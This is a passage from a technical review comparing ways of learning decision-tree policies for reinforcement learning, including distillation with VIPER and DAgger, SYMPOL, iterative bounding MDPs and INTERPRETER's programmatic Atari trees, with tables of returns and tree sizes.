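Marton and colleagues call their main distillation baseline a version of DAgger, but the procedure they describe in the appendix is simpler. The neural network plays 25 episodes, which yield about 12,500 state-action pairs, and an ordinary tree of depth 5 or 8 learns to predict the actions. They do not mention letting the tree play and collecting new labels, which is the step that defines DAgger. The appendix also has results for VIPER at the same two depths, but only for tasks with a finite set of actions, because computing VIPER's weights requires finding the worst available action.

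All methods trained for a million steps. The returns are means over five training runs with five test episodes each. On the control tasks, where MountainCar and Pendulum have continuous actions, they were:

| Policy | CartPole | Acrobot | LunarLander | MountainCar | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYMPOL | 500 | −80 | −57 | 94 | −323 |
| Plain imitation, depth 5 | 446 | −97 | −197 | 97 | −1,251 |
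| Plain imitation, depth 8 | 476 | −75 | −150 | 96 | −854 |
| VIPER, depth 5 | 457 | −77 | −200 | – | – |
| VIPER, depth 8 | 480 | −75 | −169 | – | – |
| Hardened soft tree | 128 | −205 | −221 | −10 | −1,343 |
| Soft tree | 500 | −77 | −124 | −4 | −310 |
| Neural network | 500 | −72 | 241 | 95 | −191 |

SYMPOL has the best return of any readable tree on CartPole, LunarLander and Pendulum. On Acrobot and MountainCar the distilled trees are as good.

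All the tree methods did poorly on LunarLander, and even the best return, SYMPOL's −57, is about 300 below the neural network's. Ringer and Tokic's pruned 32-leaf tree, distilled from a network, averaged 206 on the continuous version of the task. On Pendulum, too, other studies have found better trees of similar size. VIPER's 16-leaf trees averaged −207 with two torques, and Kaptein's 32-leaf DTPO-c trees reached about −200. The task versions differ, but these results make it unlikely that distillation itself caused the −854 in the table. The more probable cause is that the tree was trained to copy 25 recorded episodes, with no correction for the states it visits itself.

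The hardened soft tree is worst on every task. Its return of 128 on CartPole is far below the 499.5 that Silva and colleagues reported. Marton and colleagues used a soft tree of depth 7, with up to 127 tests to simplify, whereas Silva and colleagues chose the best of several smaller trees. The tuning may also have lowered the hardened tree's return. Marton and colleagues tuned SYMPOL on the return of the readable tree, but tuned the soft tree on its return before hardening, so the search did not favour soft trees that would keep their return once hardened.

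### Gridworlds

Marton and colleagues also tested five tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of gridworlds in which the agent sees a 3 × 3 patch of squares. The features record which object is in each square. The highest possible return is just below 1.

| Policy | Empty room, random start | Door and key | Lava gap, small | Lava gap, large | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYMPOL | 0.964 | 0.959 | 0.951 | 0.953 | 0.939 |
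| Plain imitation, depth 5 | 0.583 | 0.958 | 0.951 | 0.458 | 0.952 |
| Plain imitation, depth 8 | 0.845 | 0.961 | 0.951 | 0.799 | 0.954 |
| VIPER, depth 5 | 0.651 | 0.958 | 0.948 | 0.456 | 0.954 |
| VIPER, depth 8 | 0.845 | 0.963 | 0.948 | 0.801 | 0.954 |
| Hardened soft tree | 0.662 | 0.654 | 0.262 | 0.381 | 0.932 |
| Neural network | 0.963 | 0.963 | 0.951 | 0.760 | 0.951 |

SYMPOL is clearly ahead on two of the five tasks, for different reasons. In the empty room, the neural network scores 0.963 and the trees distilled from it score at most 0.845, so the loss comes from imitation. On the large lava gap, the network scores only 0.760, and the depth-8 distilled trees do slightly better. The soft tree scores 0.953 there and would have been a better teacher, but nobody distilled it. On the other three tasks, distilled trees of depth 5 are practically as good as SYMPOL's or slightly better.

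In DistShift, the agent has to get past lava to a goal that is always in the same corner. SYMPOL's tree solves the task, but it has only learned to follow the wall and avoid stepping into lava, which Marton and colleagues could see from its tests because the tree was small. When they moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. They then retrained SYMPOL with random positions and printed the new tree, which has seven tests and eight leaves and explicitly checks for the goal.

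### The gap between training and test return

Marton and colleagues measured how much return each method loses between training and use by comparing the validation return of the trained model with the test return of the tree they would deploy. For SYMPOL, the trained model is already the tree they would deploy.

| Task | SYMPOL | Neural network → depth-8 copy | Soft tree → hardened tree |
|---|---|---|---|
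| CartPole | 500 → 500 | 500 → 476 | 500 → 128 |
| Acrobot | −79 → −80 | −71 → −75 | −89 → −205 |
| LunarLander | −9 → −57 | 256 → −150 | −91 → −221 |
| MountainCar | 87 → 94 | 95 → 96 | −4 → −10 |
| Pendulum | −305 → −323 | −169 → −854 | −295 → −1,343 |

Cohen's d measures each gap as the difference between two means divided by the spread, and 0.8 or more counts as large. The averages over the five tasks are 2.5 for the depth-8 copies, 3.4 for the depth-5 copies, 3.1 for the hardened trees and −0.02 for SYMPOL. SYMPOL's average is close to zero partly because it did better in the test than in validation on MountainCar, which offsets smaller losses elsewhere. Its average over the other four tasks is 0.24. SYMPOL has no conversion step that could cause these losses, so the measure also picks up ordinary differences between validation and test episodes.

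A policy can have a small gap and still have a low return. On LunarLander, SYMPOL loses far less than the copies do, but it starts from a much worse policy than the neural network. The gap depends on more than the teacher's return. Marton and colleagues repeated the experiment with A2C, an earlier and less stable policy-gradient method. The A2C network also scored 500 on CartPole, but its depth-8 copy scored 223, compared with 476 for the copy of the PPO network. On Pendulum the two networks were again close (−202 and −191), while their copies scored −1,526 and −854. Marton and colleagues suspect that A2C produces less settled policies, which are harder to copy, but they did not test this. With A2C, SYMPOL still scored 500 on CartPole but fell to −502 on Pendulum.

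The thesis *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) restates the SYMPOL comparison, so it does not count as an independent replication.

### Size and return together

The average tree sizes on the control tasks, counting decision nodes and leaves, were:

| Task | SYMPOL | Plain imitation, depth 5 | Plain imitation, depth 8 | Hardened soft tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 39.4 | 61.8 | 315.0 | 14.2 |
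| Acrobot | 78.6 | 56.5 | 173.0 | 17.0 |
| LunarLander | 55.0 | 59.8 | 270.2 | 19.8 |
| MountainCar | 23.4 | 61.0 | 311.8 | 3.0 |
| Pendulum | 56.2 | 62.2 | 388.2 | 28.6 |
| Mean | 50.5 | 60.3 | 291.6 | 16.5 |

SYMPOL's trees start with 255 nodes, so pruning removes about four fifths of them. Pruning deletes tests whose outcome is already certain, either because an earlier test settles it or because the threshold lies outside the feature's range. Only SYMPOL's trees and the hardened trees were pruned this way. The depth-5 copies have close to the 63 nodes that their depth allows, so their size reflects the depth limit at least as much as the task.

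On CartPole, LunarLander and Pendulum, SYMPOL's trees are smaller than either copy and achieve higher returns. On MountainCar, they have about 12 leaves, against 31 for a depth-5 copy that performs equally well. On Acrobot, VIPER at depth 5 is both smaller and better, with at most 63 nodes and a return of −77, compared with an average of 79 nodes and a return of −80 for SYMPOL.

None of these is strictly a matching size, because Marton and colleagues ran SYMPOL at only one depth and distillation at two. SYMPOL's CartPole trees have about 20 leaves, but Vos and Verwer got near-optimal returns with four leaves. A distilled tree with 30 leaves could also be larger than necessary. Marton and colleagues left out tree sizes for MiniGrid because the pruning rules miss many redundant tests there, such as a check for lava in a square that an earlier test has already shown to contain a wall.

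### What the straight-through gradient costs

SYMPOL acts with a sharp tree but uses the gradient of a smoother one, so an update can move the parameters in a direction that doesn't improve the policy. *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* isolates this error in a supervised problem. The experiment copies a tree of depth 5, resets only the two weights in its root test, and trains the copy to recover them. The straight-through estimator got stuck at the wrong values, while a method that uses the exact gradient of a mixture of the two best leaves moved steadily towards the right ones.

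For discrete actions, the same work avoids the estimator by rewriting the tree as a neural network that chooses the same leaf. Each test computes a number whose sign decides the branch. A leaf's score is the sum of the absolute values of all these numbers, minus the absolute values for tests on the leaf's path whose sign points to the other branch. Suppose a depth-2 tree has test values of 2 at the root, −1 in the left subtree and −0.5 in the right subtree, and positive values lead right, so the state goes right and then left. The absolute values sum to 3.5, and the four leaves, from left to right, score 1.5, 0.5, 3.5 and 3.0. The leaf that the state reaches always has the highest score because nothing is subtracted from it. The network is differentiable, so PPO can train it, and it converts back into a sharp, though oblique, tree that makes the same choices.

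An earlier version of that work, *Vanilla Gradient Descent for Oblique Decision Trees* (2024), compares returns at three depths on Bipedal Walker, a simulated two-legged robot. ICCT, which uses the straight-through estimator at every test, returned 301 at depth 6, 177 at depth 7 and 112 at depth 8. The new method stayed above 300 at all three depths, although for continuous actions this version still used the estimator once, to select the leaf. The best possible return cannot fall as depth increases, so ICCT's decline must come from training. Marton and colleagues tested SYMPOL only at depth 7, so it is unknown whether SYMPOL has the same problem.

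## Why reinforcement learning that builds the tree test by test often fails

DTPO and SYMPOL update a complete tree and have to work around its lack of a useful gradient. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) avoided this problem by using an ordinary algorithm such as DQN or PPO to choose the tests one at a time, as actions. In the paper's experiments, this often gave smaller trees than VIPER at a similar return. When Kohler and colleagues repeated the CartPole experiment in their 2026 study, many runs ended with useless trees.

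### Tests as actions

An iterative bounding MDP wraps a second decision process around the original one. Its state contains the original features plus a lower and an upper bound for each feature, which record what the tests have revealed so far. The agent has two kinds of action:

- A test names a feature and a threshold. The simulator compares the feature's true value with the threshold and tightens one of the bounds. Nothing moves in the world.
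- A world action, such as pushing the cart left, has its usual effect and reward. All bounds then go back to their widest values, because the next decision starts again at the root of the tree.

The agent also receives a fixed reward ζ for each test, normally a small penalty such as −0.01. It chooses each threshold from set fractions of the distance between the feature's current bounds. With three thresholds per feature, these are a quarter, a half and three quarters.

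On the two-by-two grid from the earlier sections, both coordinates lie between 0 and 2. An agent in the top left cell tests x ≤ 1, which lowers the upper bound of x to 1, and then goes right. The bounds reset, and the agent tests x ≤ 1 again. This time the test raises the lower bound to 1, and the agent goes down to the goal. This behaviour follows the tree with one test and two leaves.

The policy matches a tree only if it chooses its action from the bounds alone and always makes the same choice for the same bounds. An agent that could read its position directly would have no reason to test anything. Extracting the tree starts with the policy's action at the widest bounds. A world action becomes a leaf, while a test becomes a decision node whose two branches are extracted the same way, each from one of the narrower sets of bounds that the test can produce.

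This restriction makes learning difficult. Q-learning rates an action by its reward plus the estimated value of the situation that follows. After every push of the cart, the bounds are back at their widest, whether the pole is upright or about to fall, so an estimate based on the bounds is the same after a good push as after a bad one. Topin and colleagues therefore train a second Q-function that receives the full state and supplies the learning targets. In the PPO version, the value network receives the full state. The finished tree doesn't need the second Q-function or the value network, because both are used only in training.

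### Smaller trees than VIPER in the original experiments

Topin and colleagues combined the construction with a version of DQN, with PPO and with MFEC, which estimates Q-values from the most similar situations in memory. VIPER imitated either a DQN or a policy computed by backward induction, which works back from the end of the task.

The experiments used three tasks. CartPole episodes lasted at most 200 steps, and its trees had a depth of at most 2. In PrereqWorld, the agent makes items, some of which require other items as ingredients, and every action before the goal item reduces the return by 1. In PotholeWorld, the agent travels 50 units along a road with three lanes. The first lane gives 10 per cent less reward per unit, and each pothole in the other two reduces the return by 5. The potholes never move, and the only feature is the agent's position. The table gives means over 50 trials.

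| Method | CartPole return | PrereqWorld return | PrereqWorld depth | PotholeWorld return | PotholeWorld depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER, DQN teacher | 200.0 | −4.00 | 5.7 | 46.3 | 6.0 |
| VIPER, backward induction | 200.0 | −4.00 | 6.0 | 46.3 | 9.2 |
| Test by test, DQN | 198.7 | −4.08 | 4.3 | 46.9 | 5.4 |
| Test by test, PPO | 199.3 | −4.04 | 4.2 | 45.4 | 1.0 |
| Test by test, MFEC | 200.0 | −4.00 | 3.9 | 49.2 | 9.7 |
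| Best possible | 200 | −4 | | 50 | |

The difference in size is clearest in PrereqWorld, where MFEC reaches the same return as VIPER with trees about two levels shallower. In a further experiment that varied the number of items, MFEC's trees were smaller than VIPER's from four items upwards, and the gap widened as the number of items increased.

Ties between equally good actions probably account for part of this gap. In the seven-item version in the table, the goal needs items 1 and 2, item 1 needs item 5, and item 2 needs item 4. Those four items can come in six orders, all optimal. The backward-induction teacher breaks ties at random, and a tree that copies it must reproduce these arbitrary choices, as on the two-by-two grid.

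Neither method found the smallest tree on average. Five leaves and a depth of 3 are enough:

- without item 1, make item 5 if it is missing, and otherwise make item 1;
- with item 1 but not item 2, make item 4 if it is missing, and otherwise make item 2;
- with both, make the goal item.

On PotholeWorld, VIPER and MFEC earn higher returns than PPO. A single-leaf tree that always stays in the first lane earns about 45, and PPO's shallow trees hardly improve on that. VIPER gains about a quarter of the remaining 5 points and MFEC more than four fifths, but MFEC's trees are the deepest in the table.

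Topin and colleagues then limited tree depth by capping how many tests the agent could make in a row. At every limit they tried, MFEC's trees earned more than VIPER's. When the limit makes trees too shallow to avoid the potholes, MFEC's tree can stay in the first lane, whereas VIPER's still imitates a teacher that changes lanes, and so hits them. The task was designed to suit this argument, since pruning its best large tree does not give its best small one.

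### The CartPole reproduction

For five years the method had little independent testing. It needs only a simulator, but Kohler and colleagues think that others misunderstood it, and they name Vos and Verwer among those who wrote that it requires a full model of the problem.

The reproduction uses the 200-step CartPole and a target depth of at most 2. It covers 12 versions of the wrapped problem, which differ in the number of thresholds, the value of ζ and the way depth is limited. Combined with different network settings, these gave 48 configurations for the modified DQN and 24 for the modified PPO, each run with 20 seeds. For comparison, DAgger and VIPER trained trees of the same maximum depth to imitate ordinary neural networks.

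| Method | Mean return, best configuration | Best single tree | Most frequent tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test by test, PPO | 139 | 175 | 12 |
| Test by test, DQN | 53 | 160 | 9.5 |

A typical imitated tree scores 185, and the best VIPER tree scores 200. The original paper reported about 199 for both methods in the table. The best configurations also used a small reward for each test (ζ = 0.01) instead of the penalty. With the original three thresholds and penalty of 0.01, the best averages were 119 for PPO and 24 for DQN.

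The most frequent trees are trivial and either push the cart the same way forever or repeat the same test forever. But the best tree from each method is small and scores only 10 to 25 points less than the typical imitated tree. One of these two trees only checks whether the pole's angular velocity is at most 0, and the typical imitated tree makes the same check with a threshold of 0.01. The other has two tests, as many as the best VIPER tree. Both methods can therefore produce a good small tree, but their results vary greatly from seed to seed, while imitation produces nearly the same tree each time.

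Differences between the reproduction and the original may have hurt the DQN version in particular. Topin and colleagues trained theirs for a million episodes, but Kohler and colleagues trained for a million steps. One episode can take up to 600 steps (200 pushes, each preceded by two tests), so the original training may have been tens or hundreds of times longer. The ordinary DQN also learned slowly in the reproduction. PPO is a fairer test because it trained for 4 million steps, compared with at most 3.2 million in the original. It still fell about 60 points short.

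The two studies also limit depth differently. Kohler and colleagues write that the original paper does not explain how it limits depth, so they either ended the episode or gave a penalty of 1 when the agent made too many tests. They rejected a ban on further tests because, in a standard MDP, every action is available in every state. But Topin and colleagues do describe using such a ban, which would have made endless testing impossible. The reproduction also leaves out MFEC, the most successful version in the original, and appears in a supplement that was not necessarily peer reviewed.

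### What the hidden state does to learning

Kohler and colleagues trace the failures to the rule that the policy may use only the bounds. This rule makes the task a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent observes only part of the true state. The best policy for such a process usually relies on memory of past observations. A tree has no such memory, because every decision starts again at the root, so the agent must find the best memoryless policy. That policy must also be deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action for a given observation.

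Finding that policy is NP-hard, even with full knowledge of the rewards and transitions, so no known method solves every such problem in time polynomial in its size. With A actions and O possible observations, there are A^O deterministic memoryless policies. On the two-by-two grid, the agent has four moves and two tests, and the bounds it observes can take nine different values, which makes 6⁹, or about 10 million, policies. A computer can check that many, so NP-hardness doesn't explain why learning fails on this grid. It concerns the worst case, and explains only why no method is guaranteed to succeed on large problems.

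For the small grid, the behaviour of the learning rules is a better explanation. The value of an action at the root is an average over all the cells where the agent might be, and the policy determines how often it is in each. If the agent always goes right, it ends up in the right column, either in the goal or stuck in the cell above it. If it then learns to go down in that column, it is almost never in the upper cell, and the value of every action at the root changes. An update that improves one choice can therefore make the value estimates used for another inaccurate. The best memoryless policy here need not maximise the value of every observation, whereas an ordinary MDP has one policy that is best in every state.

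Another problem is that a random policy can outperform every deterministic one. On the grid, an agent that flips a coin between "right" and "down" reaches the goal from any cell without testing anything. Policy-gradient methods search for such policies, but converting one into a deterministic tree removes the randomness it relies on.

Simple methods sometimes work even when part of the state is hidden. Kohler and colleagues acknowledge that Q-learning and a related algorithm, Sarsa, have worked in practice on other partially observable problems while treating the observation as if it were the state.

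### The test on a four-cell grid

To check the diagnosis, Kohler and colleagues used a grid small enough to calculate the value of each tree. The agent starts in a random cell, every action in the goal earns 1, and γ is 0.99. They replaced neural networks with tables that store a separate value for every observation and action, which rules out approximation errors. At ζ = 0.5, the approximate values are:

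| Policy | Return in the grid | Value in the wrapped problem |
|---|---|---|
| One leaf, always "right" | 50 | 50 |
| Tree with one test | 99 | 74 |
| Testing forever | – | 50 |
| Coin flip between "right" and "down" | 98 | 98 |

The one-test tree loses value in the wrapped problem because it spends every second step on a test. Without a reward for testing, its value would be about 49, slightly below that of the single leaf, so ζ is positive here, although it was meant as a penalty. The original construction avoids this by using a separate discount factor for tests, which can be set to 1. Even with ζ = 0, the tree's value would then be about 99, and the value of endless testing would be 0. Kohler and colleagues did not run the grid that way, so part of the difficulty may come from their version of the problem.

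Each algorithm was first trained 100 times for each of 100 values of ζ between 0 and 1, the range in which the one-test tree is the target. No algorithm found this tree reliably. The most common result was a single leaf, which Q-learning returned almost every time at ζ = 0.5. Versions with a second Q-function that receives the full state, as in the original method, found the one-test tree more often.

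A second experiment fixed ζ at 0.5 and tried a wide range of settings, with 10 million-step runs of each. Q-learning found the one-test tree about 3 per cent of the time. It found an optimal policy about 50 per cent of the time on the ordinary grid, and did equally well on the wrapped problem when the policy could use the full state. The extra actions alone therefore do not explain the drop. But the full-state version is also easier because an agent that sees its position can go straight to the goal without learning when to test.

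The 3 per cent is an average over good and bad settings. The success rate was only 50 per cent on an ordinary four-cell grid, which suggests that many settings were poor for any task. In the supplement, the best settings for Q-learning and Sarsa with the second Q-function are labelled "10/10", which apparently means that all ten runs succeeded. The best policy-gradient setting is labelled "4/10". So the problem is solvable, but Q-learning and Sarsa each had 768 settings to search, which is a lot for a tree with one test.

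### Learning without the hidden-state problem

The control case keeps the tests and the bounds but replaces the grid with a classification task. Each of four points in a square has one of two labels, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for naming the right label. The next point is random whatever the agent does. On this task, Q-learning, Sarsa and policy gradients consistently found the optimal tree with one test.

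The true point is still hidden, but the policy no longer affects how likely each possible point is. If the bounds leave two possible points, each is equally likely, so the expected reward for naming a label is the share of those points that have it. The bounds then behave like the state of an ordinary MDP. This supports the diagnosis, but the control case also removes the need to plan ahead in the world, because a label has no effect on later points. The experiment cannot separate the effect of that change from the effect of the change in what the bounds reveal.

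In an earlier paper from the same group, *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs*, Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2023) tested the neural version of the method on classification tasks with 16 points, which a tree of depth 2 can label perfectly. The modified PPO and a similarly modified TRPO, an older policy-gradient method, did not consistently find the best tree in five runs on each of seven tasks, even though such tasks are classed as free of the hidden-state problem in the 2026 study. Kohler and colleagues also started from a version with exact calculations and replaced one part at a time with a neural network. They concluded that approximating the Q-function or the policy was the main reason for failure.

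The CartPole runs used neural networks and had hidden state, so either could have caused the poor results. The grid results show that learning can fail without neural approximation, but not how much of the 60-point shortfall on CartPole comes from hidden state.

### Whether to prefer imitation or a fixed structure

Kohler and colleagues advise researchers to focus on imitation or on trees whose structure is fixed in advance, and call further work on the hidden-state problem a bad direction. The advice is sound for someone who needs a CartPole controller, because VIPER gets the full return at depth 2 and imitation produces good trees far more consistently.

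The evidence against the claim that the method produces smaller trees is much weaker. Kohler and colleagues did not repeat the experiments on PrereqWorld or PotholeWorld, where the original paper reported its gains in size and return. On CartPole, the depth limit was too low for the two methods' trees to differ much in size. The original finding about size, which rests on two artificial tasks, has therefore been neither confirmed nor refuted.

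Some direct methods don't have to learn each test as a separate action, so these failures don't count against direct learning in general. DTPO, which found a near-optimal CartPole tree with four leaves, and SYMPOL, by Marton and colleagues, both pass the visible state through a complete tree in one step. Kohler and colleagues include both among the fixed-structure methods they recommend. These methods may not avoid the difficulty entirely, because a small tree still has to give the same action to many different states, and the policy still affects which of those states occur.

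Better algorithms for the hidden-state problem may also exist. Kohler and colleagues mention recent methods with theoretical support, but these require an estimate of how often each true state lies behind each observation, which takes a lot of computation. Even with such an algorithm, someone would still have to choose ζ and the candidate tests, and these choices affect the tree. When Topin and colleagues gave CartPole's features wider initial bounds, the trees became deeper. When they offered ten thresholds instead of three on PotholeWorld, PPO had trouble learning a good policy.

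## Atari with object features and simulated robots

CartPole has four features and two actions, and a tree with four leaves can balance the pole. In the Atari game Seaquest, the policy receives about 180 features describing the objects on the screen and chooses among 18 actions. Simulated robots have fewer features, often 17 or fewer, but each motor can apply any torque within a range, so a leaf has to specify a torque for every motor instead of a single action.

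The main studies of these tasks all use distillation, so they show how large a distilled tree has to be, but not whether direct learning would produce a smaller one.

### VIPER's Pong trees

In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each point it wins and −1 for each point it loses, so its return lies between −21 and 21. Bastani and colleagues gave the tree the ball's position and velocity in both directions, and the position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of the agent's paddle, but no features for the opponent's paddle. They call this a seven-dimensional state, although they list eight numbers.

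The teacher was a DQN that took the screen image as input, so the tree had to reproduce the DQN's actions from different inputs. Both reached a perfect mean return of 21. The tree had 769 nodes, 385 of them leaves.

Bastani and colleagues then trained trees with VIPER and with DAgger at maximum depths from 4 to 16, and recorded the smallest tree that reached each of several returns. Converted from nodes to leaves, the sizes they print are:

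| Return | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 64 |
| 20 | 64 | 1,730 |
| 21 | 385 | 3,984 |

They describe VIPER's trees as consistently an order of magnitude smaller, but the ratio varies from 4 to 27. The smallest sizes also depend on the depths they tried. The lowest depth limit was 4, and a full tree of that depth has 16 leaves, so an even smaller tree might have matched the opponent.

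VIPER needs six times as many leaves to raise its return on Pong from 20 to 21. If returns are rescaled so that −21 is 0 and 21 is 1, a return of 20 is about 0.98. The matching size is therefore at most 64 leaves with a tolerance of 0.05 and 385 leaves with no tolerance.

Smaller trees were also faster to verify. For five random states, Bastani and colleagues computed how far the features could shift before the tree changed its action. This took under 3 seconds per state for VIPER's 385-leaf tree and 36 to 40 seconds for DAgger's 3,984-leaf tree. A verification program for neural networks took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four states and hit the one-hour limit on the fifth.

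In a simplified Pong, where a wall replaces the opponent, a tree with 16 leaves earned the full return of 250. But a logical solver found a starting position from which the tree could lose, because the paddle moved back and forth near the edge and might miss the ball. Bastani and colleagues added one test at the root to correct the move, and the solver then proved that the new tree never loses. The teacher network did not have this flaw, so a tree with the same average return as its teacher can still fail where the teacher doesn't.

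### Tests that compare two objects

Much of Pong depends on where the paddle is relative to the ball, and an axis-aligned test can't compare the two. In an invented version of the game, the vertical positions of the ball and paddle range from 0 to 1, every combination is equally likely, and the right move is up whenever the ball is above the paddle. A tree that tests the difference between the two positions needs only two leaves to pick the right move every time. An axis-aligned tree has to approximate the diagonal boundary with steps. If it divides the paddle's range into 25 strips and makes one cut on the ball's position in each, it has 50 leaves and still picks the wrong move in 1 per cent of cases.

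*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* builds on this observation. Its distillation method, INTERPRETER, adds the difference between every pair of features to the data before running CART, then translates the tree into a short Python program. The tests are oblique only in a limited sense, because each combines at most two features and only by subtraction.

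The number of pairwise differences grows with the square of the number of features. Seaquest's 172 features in that study give 14,706 differences, and the program ran out of memory on the largest games. INTERPRETER therefore drops features that never change, such as the horizontal position of a Pong paddle. This leaves 54 features and 1,431 differences in Seaquest.

The experiments cover eight games: Asterix, Boxing, Freeway, Kangaroo, Pong, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Tennis. The features are object coordinates, which the tool OCAtari reads from the console's memory. The simulator sometimes repeats the previous action at random, so a policy can't succeed by memorising a fixed sequence of moves. The teachers are PPO networks trained for 20 million steps. Each run fits ten trees, collecting 10,000 new steps of play before each one, and keeps the best tree.

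INTERPRETER's size limits count leaves as nodes, so a limit of 16 nodes allows 8 leaves and a limit of 64 allows 32. With 16 nodes, its trees outperformed their teachers on Asterix, Pong and Space Invaders. With 64, they matched or beat the teacher on six of the eight games. The paper describes the scores on the other two as comparable, but also reports that no tree of this size matched the teacher on Tennis.

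Axis-aligned trees of the same sizes scored far below the teachers. This holds only for small trees, since VIPER's axis-aligned trees scored 20 on Pong with 64 leaves and 21 with 385. With 16 leaves, VIPER only tied with the opponent, while one of INTERPRETER's Pong programs scored 15.5 with the equivalent of 8 leaves. The two studies used different features and versions of the game, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the oblique tests.

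The printed Pong program has seven tests, four of which compare two features. Its root checks the vertical distance between paddle and ball, which is easy to understand. Another test subtracts the ball's vertical position from its horizontal position, and a program for Seaquest subtracts a submarine's earlier horizontal position from a shark's vertical one. These last two tests don't measure a distance between objects, so the claim that oblique tests leave the policy just as readable is true of some tests but doubtful for ones like these.

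### What a small program reveals

One of the seven tests in the Pong program checks the height of the opponent's paddle. The opponent follows the ball so closely that the two heights are 99.9 per cent correlated, so a policy can use the paddle's height instead of the ball's and still win. Such a policy does badly in a modified game in which the opponent stands still after returning the ball. Replacing the paddle's height with the ball's in that test preserved the score in the normal game and prevented the drop in the modified one.

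A similar edit worked on Seaquest. The game gives no reward for collecting divers, and neither the teacher nor the tree brought them to the surface. After the researchers added a line that sends the submarine up once it has a diver, it rescued at least one diver in 98.5 per cent of games, up from 18.6 per cent. The edited tree was limited to 16 leaves, and finding the right place for such a change would be much harder in a tree with 385.

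Tennis shows that a tree can perform poorly for reasons other than its size. The player needs a different strategy in each half of the court, so the researchers distilled one 32-node tree for each half and added a test that chooses between them. The combined tree did better than a single 64-node tree, although it has only one more node. The single tree therefore had nearly enough nodes for a better policy, but CART did not find it, perhaps because its greedy search overlooked the first split, as on the Xor problem.

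Even a large tree can't make up for a missing feature. If the list of objects in Seaquest leaves out the oxygen gauge, the policy has no input that shows when to surface for air. In MsPacman, the maze walls may be treated as background and left out. The features also need a meaning that a person can recognise. The trees in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) don't meet this requirement, because the tests on MsPacman and RoadRunner use 16 unnamed outputs of a neural network as features.

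### Whether VIPER's weights make trees smaller

Bastani and colleagues' Pong experiment is the main evidence that weighting states by how much a mistake would reduce the return gives smaller trees. Vos and Verwer also describe VIPER's trees as significantly smaller than DAgger's. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* reports a conflicting result on the original Atari Pong, where trees of the same size had similar average returns with and without the weights. The paper suggests three possible reasons.

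The first explanation is the teacher, because a PPO network supplies only action probabilities for the weights, not Q-values. A later study, *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025), supports this explanation. It used DQN teachers on four Atari games, and the weighted method had the best returns. However, it averaged over several kinds of policy, not just trees, and repeated each method only five times.

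Oblique tests may also reduce the gain from choosing which of the teacher's actions to copy first, because a small tree that uses them may copy nearly all of the important ones.

The remaining explanation is the size limit. Bastani and colleagues limited depth, and a tree of depth 16 can have up to 65,536 leaves. CART keeps splitting as long as the labels in a leaf differ, even where the choice of action hardly affects the return. INTERPRETER limits the number of leaves instead, which makes CART choose the most useful splits first. If this explanation is right, many of the 3,984 leaves in DAgger's Pong tree were unnecessary, and a leaf limit or pruning would have removed them without any weighting. Neither study tested the three explanations separately.

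### Scoring how readable a policy is

Leaf counts ignore how hard each test is to read, and they can't be used to compare a tree with a small neural network. The INTERPRETER experiments tried two other measures. One was a survey in which 19 machine-learning practitioners looked at Pong policies from four methods and gave INTERPRETER's program the highest ratings for explainability, interpretability and trust. But the instructions told them they didn't need to read the policies carefully, and nobody asked them to predict an action. The ratings therefore reflect first impressions, and because the survey included only one tree, they give no information about the effect of size.

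The other measure, the time a computer needs to choose an action, depended far more on the software than on the policy. On Pong, a tree took about 204 microseconds in scikit-learn, the library that fits it, but 10 microseconds as a plain Python program.

Kohler and colleagues' 2025 study addresses this problem by first rewriting every policy as simple Python code that performs one operation after another. It then scores the code in two ways:

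- The time per decision stands for the effort of working out a single action by hand.
- The size of the program in bytes stands for the effort of reading the whole policy.

A tree can do well on the first score and badly on the second because each decision follows only one path from root to leaf. Without the rewriting, policies of the same kind scored almost the same regardless of how many parameters they had.

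Kohler and colleagues distilled about 40,000 policies for eight control problems, four simulated robots and four Atari games. They fitted axis-aligned and oblique trees, linear policies, and neural networks with two hidden layers of 2 to 16 units. They report tree sizes of 4 to 128 "nodes", but it is unclear what they counted as a node. Their table gives twice as many leaves as nodes, which is impossible for a binary tree of these sizes. The earlier INTERPRETER paper counted two nodes for every leaf, so the largest trees may have had 64 leaves.

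Trees were easier to follow than neural networks when measured by time per decision, but when measured by program size, a network could be easier to read than a tree with a similar number of parameters. The best combination of return and readability came from a tree on Pong and a small network on LunarLander. Only relatively simple policies solved Pong, which fits the idea that a size limit can prevent overfitting to the teacher's data.

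Kohler and colleagues found fairly readable policies that solved Pong, which has 20 features, and HalfCheetah, a running robot with 17. No policy solved Seaquest, which has 180. INTERPRETER's good results across the eight games don't necessarily contradict this, because the two studies measured different things. INTERPRETER's score is the tree's return divided by its teacher's, so a tree can match a weak teacher and still play badly. The later study, by Kohler and colleagues, counted a game as solved when a policy reached a fixed return, which was 2,000 for Seaquest and 14 for Pong. INTERPRETER's 8-leaf Pong program had a return of 15.5, which would pass the Pong threshold but is below the perfect score of 21.

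To find out what makes a task hard for readable policies, Kohler and colleagues trained a model to predict time per decision and program size from properties of each task. The number of features had the largest influence on both, with 81 per cent of the total importance for time per decision and 36 per cent for program size. This is weak evidence that tasks with more features need larger trees, because there were only 16 tasks and the three with more than 24 features were all Atari games. The number of features also directly affects the size of linear policies. A linear policy for Breakout, with 452 features and four actions, has 1,808 weights however easy the game is, whereas a tree uses only the features that appear in its tests.

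### Trees for simulated robots

HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Hopper and Swimmer are standard robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Their reward depends mainly on how fast they move forward. HalfCheetah and Walker2d each have six motors, so each leaf of the tree outputs six torques, and CART has to predict these numbers instead of choosing among actions.

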